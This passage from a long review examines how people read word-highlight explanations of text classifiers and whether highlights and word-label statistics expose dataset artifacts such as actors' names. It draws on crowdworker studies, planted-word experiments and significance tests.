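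Names appear in these experiments only by chance. In one sentence, the workers rated the final word of "Great Service, Thanks Don." Another sentence contained the name David Bundren, and a participant gave the last name the lowest rating, commenting that the model "probably didn't even notice" it. The word was very light in colour, so this may have been a fair reading of the highlight. A participant who saw no reason why punctuation would be important gave a full stop a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", which shows more clearly how an expectation can override a highlight.

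Later papers sometimes cite this work for more than it measured. Qu, Arguello and Wang, for instance, cite it as showing that people made up wrong reasons for random highlights. Participants could leave comments, but the experiments measured how important people thought a word was, not their reasons.

Neighbouring words can also distort how readers interpret a highlight. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with 100 crowdworkers and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. For 64 of the workers the colours were random, and for the other 36 they came from SHAP. The researchers distinguished unrelated neighbours from pairs that form a unit, such as "ice hockey". A pair counted as a unit if it was a grammatical phrase in the sentence and its two words occurred together unusually often. Full names are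 typical units, and one example is "Udo Dirkschneider".

With random colours, a word seemed more important if the word to its left belonged to the same unit and had a darker colour. So in "Steven Spielberg", a dark "Steven" would probably make a moderately coloured "Spielberg" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a dark "boring" next to the name would make the name seem less important. With SHAP colours, the influence within a unit came from the word on the right and did not always go in the same direction. The evidence seems strong enough to show that neighbours matter, but not to predict how they would affect a particular name.

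Some of these distortions are easy to remove. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar above each word, the effect of word length disappeared because all bars had the same width. Most other effects remained. Changing the display can't remove a reader's belief that a full stop or a name is unimportant.

Many displays also fail to show which label a word supported, because they use a single colour that shows only how much the word mattered. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used such a display in one version of a study on the Chicago hotel reviews, marking the ten most important words in the same colour. Readers can work out for themselves which label "boring" supports, but unaided participants in the Amazon experiment did no better than chance when judging this for odd words.

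### Placebo explanations

If people can make sense of random colours, they may also feel or perform better with an explanation that contains no information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 crowdworkers on a task that did not involve text. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and had to say which model would be more accurate in real use.

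One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had the better score on held-out listings from its own city, but it did worse on the New York listings used in the final test. Similarly, a text classifier that relies on shortcuts has a misleadingly high score on its own collection. One group saw SHAP explanations, two groups saw the coefficients of simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), and the placebo group saw random importance scores in the same kind of bar chart.

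The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The larger feature set added eight features, most of them categorical, to the 19 numerical ones in the smaller set.

| Explanation | Overall | With 27 features | With 19 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| Random scores (placebo) | 54.8 | 60.2 | 49.5 |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Ridge coefficients | 50.9 | 46.7 | 55.1 |

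With 27 features, people did better with random scores than with the true coefficients of either linear model. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants who learned nothing from the explanation chose the model with the lower displayed error. That rule gave the right answer in five of ten trials with the smaller set and six of ten with the larger, very close to the placebo group's results.

Compared with a placebo, SHAP therefore helped by about 9 points with 27 features and 3 points with 19. Without the placebo group, it might have appeared to help by almost 20 points over chance with 27 features. The explanation methods are harder to compare with each other, because the ridge and lasso groups also judged different underlying models from the SHAP group.

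Studies of highlights need the same control. People who see a highlighted review can also read it, so some of what they conclude about the model will come from the text rather than the highlights.

### Four mistaken conclusions

A reader who meets an odd highlight can go wrong in at least four ways:

- take the name for sentiment, as if "Spielberg" were a form of praise
- blame the explanation method, although the classifier did rely on the name
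- distrust a sound model because a valid word, such as "fit", looks absurd
- trust a faulty model because the highlighted words seem to make sense

None of the experiments above measured how often people mistake a name for a sentiment word. The closest evidence comes from two experiments, with 364 participants in total, on explanations of how a prediction would change if a feature were different. These explanations made people more likely to believe that the feature causes the outcome in the real world, although the explanations gave no evidence of this. A warning that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. By analogy, a reader who sees "Spielberg" highlighted might conclude that his involvement makes critics like a film, which could be true but isn't supported by the highlight.

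The researchers in these studies didn't directly ask participants whether they blamed the explanation method. The participant who gave a red full stop a 3 may have doubted the software or may have given their own opinion. Doubting the software would have been correct in that experiment, because the colours weren't based on any model.

There is better evidence that readers distrust a sound model. When unaided participants in Qu, Arguello and Wang's study got a word's direction right, about half the time they still denied that the word was strong evidence, although it was. Trust ratings also rose with the combined tools, which is consistent with this distrust. But the participants were judging a classifier they did not have to use, so it is unclear how many people would abandon a good system because of a few strange highlights.

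Researchers have also measured misplaced trust, but not specifically for artifact words. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) combined an experiment with recordings of people thinking aloud. Explanations that pointed to features did not improve people's decisions and made them follow the AI more often when it was wrong. Explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions. Experiments in which people know they are looking for a model's faults measure something different, because ordinary readers have no such hint.

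A strange highlight can also help readers catch a wrong prediction. Chen and colleagues observed that people sometimes used their intuition about features to discredit a prediction. Someone who sees a positive label on "Spielberg, boring film" with only the name highlighted may reason that a name is no evidence of quality and overrule the classifier. They would be right, even if they had never heard of dataset artifacts. The same reasoning would be wrong for "Chicago", because the word's link to fake reviews does hold among paid writers.

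*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023), which includes a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, argues that explanations can draw people's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features. So a reader wondering why "Spielberg" is highlighted may overlook what the rest of the review says.

### Why faithful explanations can get bad ratings

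These habits also affect research, because researchers often ask people to rate explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes two common ways to score plausibility. One compares the model's highlights with words that human annotators marked, and the other asks people directly for their opinion. Both methods penalise an explanation for faithfully highlighting an artifact word.

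The toy classifier shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose again that its weights are only +0.2 for "wonderful", +1.6 for "spielberg" and +0.1 for "film". It gives "Spielberg, wonderful film" a 0.87 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "Spielberg" and another highlights "wonderful".

| Highlighted word | Would a person mark it? | Drop in probability without it | Probability from the word alone |
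|---|---|---|---|
| spielberg | No | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| wonderful | Yes | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The name is the better explanation by both deletion tests but worthless by the human standard. The human standard can be even more misleading when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose the classifier labels "Spielberg, boring film" positive. Annotators who know the review is negative would mark "boring". An explanation that gave "boring" as the reason for the positive label would then match their marks perfectly, although the word counted against that label. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human-marked words out of tests of faithfulness because an evaluation has to work for wrong predictions too.

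*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, asks raters whether they would select similar words to justify the label. Highlights that closely match a person's choice get a 5, and irrelevant ones get a 1. By this rule, a highlight on "Canada" would get a 1 in the online comments where 94% of the texts with that word were toxic, even if the classifier had used nothing else. The study also asks the same raters to score faithfulness from 1 to 5, although Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people can't judge faithfulness by looking.

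A few artifacts are enough to change which method ranks first. Suppose researchers collect ratings for 100 explanations from each of two methods, and the classifier relied on genuine words in 90 cases and on artifact words in 10. A perfectly faithful method gets a 5 for each of the 90 and a 1 for each of the 10, an average of 4.6. A method that always highlights the most opinionated word gets a 5 every time, so it ranks first even though it hides all ten shortcuts. Sun likewise warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure spurious correlations.

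How often this happens with real models is less certain. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness. But the explanations were sentences that language models wrote about their own answers, GPT-4o judged their plausibility, and the researchers advise caution because the sample was small. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, which could produce this correlation across models even if the most convincing explanation from a given model were often wrong.

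For highlights, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports one result in the opposite direction. A measure of agreement with human-marked words had a correlation of −0.28 with a version of comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. The correlation is weak, and neither study separated predictions that relied on artifact words from the rest. An average over all predictions could show that plausible explanations are usually faithful but miss the few cases in which a name decided the label.

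## Do highlights reveal an artifact that nobody is looking for?

A developer checking a classifier usually doesn't know whether it has learned a shortcut, let alone which word is responsible. Highlights would be most useful if they exposed the word anyway. Early experiments suggested they could, but later ones, in which people didn't know what to look for, were much less encouraging.

### Two early successes

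Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could pick the better of the two classifiers for newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The classifier trained on cleaned posts was the better one, although it scored lower on held-out posts.

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier side by side. They chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each, and each version paired either LIME or a simpler method with one of two ways of selecting the posts. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and a selection procedure called submodular pick.

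Submodular pick tries to cover as many important words as possible with few texts. It first gives each word j an importance

I(j) = √( Σᵢ |W(i,j)| )

where W(i,j) is the word's LIME score in text i. It then adds texts one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose a header word has a score of 0.3 in 220 of 1,000 posts, and a name has the same score in three. Their importances are 8.1 and 0.9. With room for only six posts, the procedure will almost certainly include the header word and may well leave out the name.

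In the other experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with the parts of each photograph that had led to the prediction.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
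|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Several features made these tasks easier than ordinary checking. The crowd workers knew they had to choose between two classifiers, and could compare them on the same posts. "Posting" and "Host" obviously have nothing to do with religion, and "Posting" was very common in the data. The students knew about spurious correlations, and every prediction they saw depended on snow. The ten pictures also included a husky in snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified, so an attentive student could find the answer without any explanation, as twelve did.

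The husky experiment also lacked a comparison group. Some students might have changed their minds because they were asked the same questions twice, though a jump from 12 to 25 is hard to attribute to repetition alone. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so it is unclear whether explanations would have lowered trust in that too. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes made on the newsgroup data and never noticed its problems, which suggests that highlights can help people notice problems they would miss by reading the texts alone.

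### When the user has no warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user does not know about the artifact. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier had learned the artifact, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the artifact's class, and sound if, for each artifact, fewer than 10% switched.

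They then measured the visual similarity between heatmaps, the image equivalent of highlights. They interpret values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for integrated gradients and the hospital tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
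| Sound classifier on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty and sound classifiers on an image without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In the dog photographs, the heatmaps marked the tag almost as clearly for a classifier that ignored it as for one that relied on it. A developer who saw the first classifier's heatmap could easily conclude, wrongly, that it relied on the tag. When the artifact was a blurred background, none of the heatmap methods reliably showed that the faulty classifier depended on it.

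The last row is harder to interpret. The two classifiers' heatmaps differed considerably even on images without a tag, but a developer usually has no sound copy of the classifier for comparison. Even with one, a difference between heatmaps of an untagged hand would not point to a hospital tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about possible artifacts, those who saw no explanations gave both the sound and the faulty classifier a median of 4. Those who saw gradient heatmaps gave the sound one 4 and the faulty one 3. The heatmaps seem to have made them more cautious, but they did not reject the faulty classifier, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

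Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3. Its median was 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, so someone has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it. It doesn't help with an artifact that nobody suspects.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the heatmaps contain more information than these results suggest. They also found a weakness in the similarity measures. In a toy example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artifacts, barely below a perfect heatmap's score of 1.000.

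Their alternative replaces the human reader with another classifier. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 of each kind to train a detector to predict, from a single explanation, whether the classifier relied on the artifact. The score is the detector's accuracy on the remaining 60 classifiers, where guessing gives 50%.

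With integrated gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and almost always on another. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that contained no artifact and belonged to a class the artifact had never been linked to. People looking at these heatmaps would see nothing unusual.

This shows that the information exists, but the detector had a large advantage over a developer. It learned from 140 classifiers whose faults the researchers already knew, and each detector was tested only on the kind of artifact it had trained on. Unlike a reader, it did not have to discover anything unknown. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers need new techniques to make the information usable. Their reply qualifies the claim that explanations contain no trace of unknown artifacts, but the finding about people largely stands.

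More recent work supports the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with a label.

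Five attribution methods gave the watermark high scores in all three cases, including for networks trained without it. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores for that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

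Text doesn't have edges the way images do, so this result doesn't transfer directly to text. But it does show that finding a planted artifact proves little about a method unless researchers also test the method on a classifier that ignores the artifact. The husky experiment did not include this test.

### Do planted words reach the top of the ranking?

The closest equivalent for text is an example in which a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 labelled a review containing the name "eastwood". Different explanation methods gave the name the highest score, the lowest score or something in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to sentiment would not know what to conclude. LIME ranked the name lowest in the original example, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), but gave it a middling score in a later account with the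 same title by two of the same researchers (Filippova and Ebert, 2022). Random sampling or a change of settings could explain the difference.

No one knows how important "eastwood" really was to that prediction, so the example can't show which method was right. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted words whose importance they could verify. They added invented words to the vocabulary and enlarged each training set by 20% with altered texts, whose labels followed one of three rules:

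- **One word:** the presence of a particular word determines the label.
- **Word in context:** a word determines the label only if another particular word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two words determine the label together, and reversing their order reverses the label.

The two-word rules imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little. For these rules, the researchers also planted the words singly in ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the classifier had to learn the combination.

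They then tested each classifier on texts whose labels depended only on the rule. To pass the check, the classifier had to be right almost every time, and the same kind of classifier trained on the original data had to be at chance. The classifiers being checked scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. Nothing but the planted words predicted the label in those texts, so the classifiers must have used them.

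The methods' scores are precision values, calculated as

precision = average over texts of (planted words among the top k) / k

where k is 1 for the one-word rule and 2 for the others. The table gives the results for SST-2 with BERT and with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. "Gradient length" scores a word by the length of its gradient vector, and "gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector.

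| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

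Gradient × input always found the single planted word for the LSTM but missed it in 71% of texts for BERT. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half the words in a two-word rule. Bastings and colleagues suspect that connections that let information skip layers make BERT's gradients less noisy. LIME was the most consistent, though its precision for the word-in-context rule in BERT fell to 0.77 on the longer IMDB reviews and 0.59 on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

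Small settings can matter as much as the choice of method. The results for integrated gradients in the table use a neutral token as the baseline. With the more common baseline of zeros, precision for a single word in BERT drops from 0.71 to 0.29, the same as for gradient × input. Averaging the numbers in a word's gradient instead of taking its length lowers precision from 0.99 to about 0.4, because positive and negative numbers cancel out. On the toxicity data, gradient length put the single planted word at the top of the ranking, while a reader using averaged gradients would have had to go more than 40 words down, on average, to find it.

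Filippova and Ebert recommend gradient length for checking BERT classifiers. This score has no sign, so it could show that "Spielberg" mattered but not which label the name supported.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would find a real name. The planted words perfectly predicted the label and occurred in every test text, whereas "Spielberg" appears alongside opinion words that also influence the prediction, and sometimes appears with the opposite label. Each figure also comes from a single trained classifier. The protocol is most convincing when a method fails, because a method that can't find a word that entirely determines the prediction is unlikely to find a subtler one.

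### Telling a planted actor from any other actor

The test by Bastings and colleagues did not check for false alarms. Eshuijs and colleagues came closer with their GPT-2 classifiers, which had learned to associate planted actors' names with sentiment. They inserted either the name of the actor linked to negative reviews or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A good method should give the actor's name clearly higher scores, since the random name has no learned link to either label.

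They compared LIME and integrated gradients with their own method, Head-based Token Attribution. It uses the attention heads that carry a name's effect to the prediction, and calculates

score of word i = Σ (attention to word i) × (how far the information from word i favours one label)

where the sum is over the heads with a strong effect on the label. The second factor supplies the direction that raw attention weights lack.

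Head-based Token Attribution and LIME both separated planted from random names better than integrated gradients did. The two had about the same AUROC, but Head-based Token Attribution left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to set a threshold for flagging suspicious names. It also needs only one run of the classifier per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

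However, the researchers specified which name each method should score. A reader has to notice the name among all the other words, and the comparison does not show how often it ranked first. The new method can also mislead when a classifier does read the whole text. GPT-2 may collect information about a sentence at its final full stop, which would then receive a high score even though it conveys no sentiment.

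### Highlighting words in the training texts

All the methods so far highlight words in the text being classified. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also search the training data. Their method, training-feature attribution, combines feature attribution with instance attribution. It finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the words that made those texts influential.

Suppose a classifier labels the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic. Instance attribution might retrieve the training tweet "shut up!", but most readers would assume that this tweet was influential because it is rude. Training-feature attribution could highlight its exclamation mark, which suggests that the classifier has learned to treat punctuation as a sign of toxicity. It can also highlight words in the training tweet that do not appear in the new one.

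One way to find the important words is to calculate how the influence of a training text would change if its words changed slightly:

∇ₓ I(t, x, y)

Here I is the influence of training text x, with label y, on the prediction for the new text t. A developer can read the highlights directly or have software count which words most often rank first in the influential texts. Another version trains a small logistic regression to distinguish the most influential training texts from the least influential, and reports the words with the largest weights.

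Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested these versions on a known artifact, the numeric ratings in IMDB reviews. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and selected 100 test reviews that contained a rating. To see whether BERT used the ratings, they edited them in three ways:

| Edit | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Delete the rating | 9% |
| Replace rating r with 10 − r | 34% |
| Put 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

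Replacing a rating with a misleading one changed the predicted label far more often than removing the rating did, presumably because the rest of the review usually supported the same label as the original rating. The classifier therefore did use ratings as a shortcut, even though most predictions stayed the same without them.

The next table gives the percentage of the 100 test reviews for which a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. Randomly chosen words would include such a number in 1.7% of cases.

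| How the method scores words | In the test review itself | In similar training reviews | In training reviews with high estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | 53% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | not applicable | 99% | 48% |

The last two columns are versions of training-feature attribution. The best scored 99%, but the worst scored 48%, considerably lower than plain gradients on the test review. Instance attribution alone, with every word in the retrieved texts counted equally, scored 0%.

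These percentages measure how often a method listed a rating, but not whether it did so only when the rating mattered. BERT kept its prediction in most reviews even after the most misleading edit. A rating can affect BERT's confidence without changing the label, so 99% isn't necessarily too high, but some of those cases could be false alarms. A fuller test would have included a classifier that ignored ratings.

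A developer looking for an unknown artifact would also have no obvious way to choose a version. In a language-inference task where the artifact was overlap between two sentences, the versions based on similar training texts did best, scoring 72% and 81%, while those based on estimated influence scored 38% and 40%. For the IMDB ratings, however, the gradient version had done better with estimated influence.

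The researchers found artifacts they had not known about in a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. In misclassified tweets, ordinary feature attribution highlighted the full stop, the colon, "@", "you" and "the", while training-feature attribution highlighted "@", the exclamation mark, "white", "trash", "you" and "is". Covering all occurrences of "white" flipped 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and covering "you" flipped 14%, compared with 2% for a random word. "White trash" is an insult, so those two words may be partly genuine signs of hate speech, but "is" and the full stop clearly are not.

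This is one of the better examples of highlights exposing something unexpected, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues already knew that something was wrong. Earlier research had shown that such classifiers too often rate tweets in African-American English as toxic. The researchers examined the misclassified tweets to find out why, with no particular word in mind.

### Nine students and three planted artifacts

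A method that lists the right word still depends on someone recognising it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this with nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. They planted three kinds of artifact in IMDB training reviews:

- **Adjectives:** one of six neutral adjectives inserted into positive reviews.
- **First names:** names in positive reviews replaced with one of six common first names.
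- **Pronouns:** male pronouns kept for positive reviews and female ones for negative reviews, with the others changed to "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the label. Each student completed three tasks, each with a different artifact and a different type of explanation, paired at random. A task consisted of ten misclassified reviews with explanations. The students knew they were looking for words that went with a sentiment, and could type their own texts into the classifier to check a guess.

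| Explanation | Artifacts found | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlights in the test review (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlights in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Training reviews can be long, and most students who saw them whole gave up early. Highlights helped a great deal, especially those in the training reviews. Students who found an artifact nearly always matched it to the right label.

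With nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% may not be reliable. The results also combine all three artifacts, so they don't show whether first names were easier or harder to spot than adjectives and pronouns.

Even the best figure is below half, although the students had relevant experience, knew that an artifact existed, saw only mistakes and could run their own tests. Someone who glances at highlights while using a classifier has none of these advantages and would probably find fewer.

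### Newer models and tools

The newest tests of highlights on planted text artifacts still use fairly small models. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked the share of attribution that went to planted markers while training two compact networks, but left open how the approach would work on larger ones. The figures for BERT are therefore weak evidence of how well highlights would work on current large language models, particularly since the ranking of methods differed even between BERT and an LSTM.

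Some newer tools look at a network's internal features instead of scoring individual words. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes how this led researchers to an artifact they had not been looking for. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then checked the endings of the texts and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

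The same study shows that the discovery didn't require the new tool, because an ordinary logistic regression on the network's activity also responded most strongly to punctuation. The discovery depended on the researchers asking why a punctuation feature should predict who wrote a text.

Asking a language model to read the data is simpler but less dependable. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted correlations in a dataset and asked a language model to list up to ten correlations in each batch of 1,000 texts. Whether the model found the planted ones could depend on the order of the texts, while the sparse autoencoder recovered them. The test looked only for correlations in the data and did not involve a classifier that might have learned them.

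### What has to go right

An ordinary highlight exposes an artifact word only if someone reads a text that contains the word, the method gives it a high score, and the reader recognises it as an artifact.

Rare names often fail at the start. If a word occurs in a share q of all texts, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen texts contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For "Posting", with q = 0.22, ten texts give a 92% chance of seeing the word at least once. For a name in 0.3% of reviews, ten reviews give a 3% chance, and a reader would need about 1,000 to reach 95%. Yet names planted at that rate badly misled the classifiers of Eshuijs and colleagues, so a shortcut can seriously distort predictions on the texts it affects and still almost never appear in a small sample of explanations. Training-feature attribution can help if the training texts it retrieves contain the name, but it is most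 likely to retrieve such texts when the prediction being explained involves the name.

If the name appears, its score depends on the method, the network and the settings. A developer can reduce the risk of missing it by first testing the method on a classifier of the same kind that relies on planted words, as Bastings and colleagues suggest. Testing a classifier that ignores those words is also sensible, because a method that highlights every name would pass the first test and cause constant false alarms.

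Recognizing a highlighted word as an artifact is the least studied step, and some experiments assume that readers will do it. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to product reviews and had a simulated user distrust each one as soon as it appeared in an explanation. Real readers have to decide for themselves which words to distrust. "Posting" looks wrong in a decision about religion, but a director's name is a normal part of a film review, so readers may not question a highlighted "Spielberg" in a review full of praise.

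The name is much more noticeable when it causes a mistake, such as a positive label for "Spielberg, boring film". Such mistakes are rare in held-out texts from the same collection. The nine students saw mistakes only because the researchers had broken the link between the planted words and the labels in the test reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest challenge for their approach is building a set of suitably difficult texts. This is hardest when the artifact is unknown, since a developer who doesn't suspect "Spielberg" has no reason to collect negative reviews of his films.

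## How can suspicious words be listed before anyone reads an explanation?

Software can check every word in the training texts and list suspicious ones for people to examine, without waiting for them to turn up in a highlight. The simplest methods only count how often each word occurs with each label, so they don't need a trained classifier.

### Counting words and labels

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share among the texts that contain a word with its share among all texts:

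PMI = ln( p̂(label | word) / p̂(label) )

If half of all reviews are positive and every review containing a given word is positive, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the positive label is ln 2, or 0.69. This is the maximum, whether the word appears in one review or a thousand. Gardner and colleagues note that a strict PMI ranking would therefore return words that occur only once, so researchers have had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs.

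Their own test, which follows from their view that no single word should reveal the label, takes frequency into account. It computes

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word is uninformative. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 1/2.

Suppose a director's name occurs in 25 reviews, 20 of them positive. Then z is (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25/25), or 3.0. If the label of each review were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.004. (This is the exact two-sided p-value. The normal approximation behind z gives 0.003, and it gets worse for rarer words.)

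The table compares the name with four other words, using invented counts from a large, balanced collection.

| Word | Reviews | Positive | PMI | z | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a one-off typo | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1 |
| a lucky word | 5 | 5 | 0.69 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| the director's name | 25 | 20 | 0.47 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| "wonderful" | 200 | 180 | 0.59 | 11.3 | below 10⁻³² |
| "film" | 100,000 | 51,000 | 0.02 | 6.3 | below 10⁻⁹ |

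PMI ranks the typo and the lucky word highest, while z ranks "wonderful" and "film" highest. The name is fourth by PMI and third by z. "Film" scores so high because z measures the strength of the evidence for a link rather than the strength of the link, and 100,000 reviews provide a lot of evidence for a tiny imbalance. For the same reason, larger datasets produce longer lists. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer suspicious words in about a quarter of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, than in the full dataset.

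Even weak links between common words and labels can affect a classifier. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a trained classifier each word on its own. The label's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a classifier treats the words in a sentence.

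They also counted every occurrence, so a text that repeats a word counts several times. For names, it is safer to count the reviews that contain each name, because one review can mention Spielberg six times.

### How strict should the test be?

A p-value of 0.004 looks convincing if only one word is tested, but among 20,000 words, up to 80 would have a p-value that low by chance even if none were linked to the label. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words tested, which gives 0.0000025. The name's p-value is about 1,600 times that threshold.

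With this threshold, a word that always has the same label must occur in at least 20 reviews to be listed, and a name with a four-to-one split must occur in about 65. Gardner and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.01 divided by 28,000 words.

A classifier can learn from names that fail such a test. The planted actors' names with a split of roughly 19 to 5 would have had a p-value of 0.007, but they lowered accuracy when they were misleading. Training has no significance threshold, so any correlation that helps fit the labels can affect the weights.

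Minimum counts cause the same problem. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set for commonsense knowledge, applies the z-statistic only to words with at least 20 occurrences and flags 83 of 3,852 words. The cut-off removes unreliable scores, but it also excludes every name that occurs fewer than 20 times.

False-discovery control is a compromise. It accepts that some words on the list will be there by chance and limits their expected share. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the developer sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last position i at which

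p(i) ≤ q × i / m

where m is the number of words tested and q is the acceptable share of chance words. Every word up to that position goes on the list. With m at 20,000 and q at 0.05, the director's name gets in if at least 1,631 words, itself included, have p-values as low as its own. The threshold therefore adapts to the data, and a collection with many strong links lets weaker ones through.

However, q applies to the list as a whole. Suppose the list has 1,700 words and about 85 are there by chance. If 1,500 are strong opinion words such as "wonderful", nearly all of those 85 will be among the other 200, where a developer would look for artifacts. More than 40% of those 200 could be false alarms. One remedy is to test the names separately. With 500 names, the director needs only 41 names with p-values that low, or 11 if q is 0.2.

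Testing the surviving words again on separate data removes more of the words linked to a label only by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava combine such a retest with false-discovery control in UNMASK. But these counts can't distinguish an artifact such as "Spielberg" from a genuine word such as "wonderful", because an artifact that runs through the whole collection will usually pass the retest too.

### Matching similar sentences

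Wang and Culotta tried to distinguish words that determine the label from incidental ones by comparing sentences. If "wonderful" determines the label, similar sentences with a different word in its place should often have the opposite label. If "Spielberg" is incidental, swapping it should make little difference to the label.

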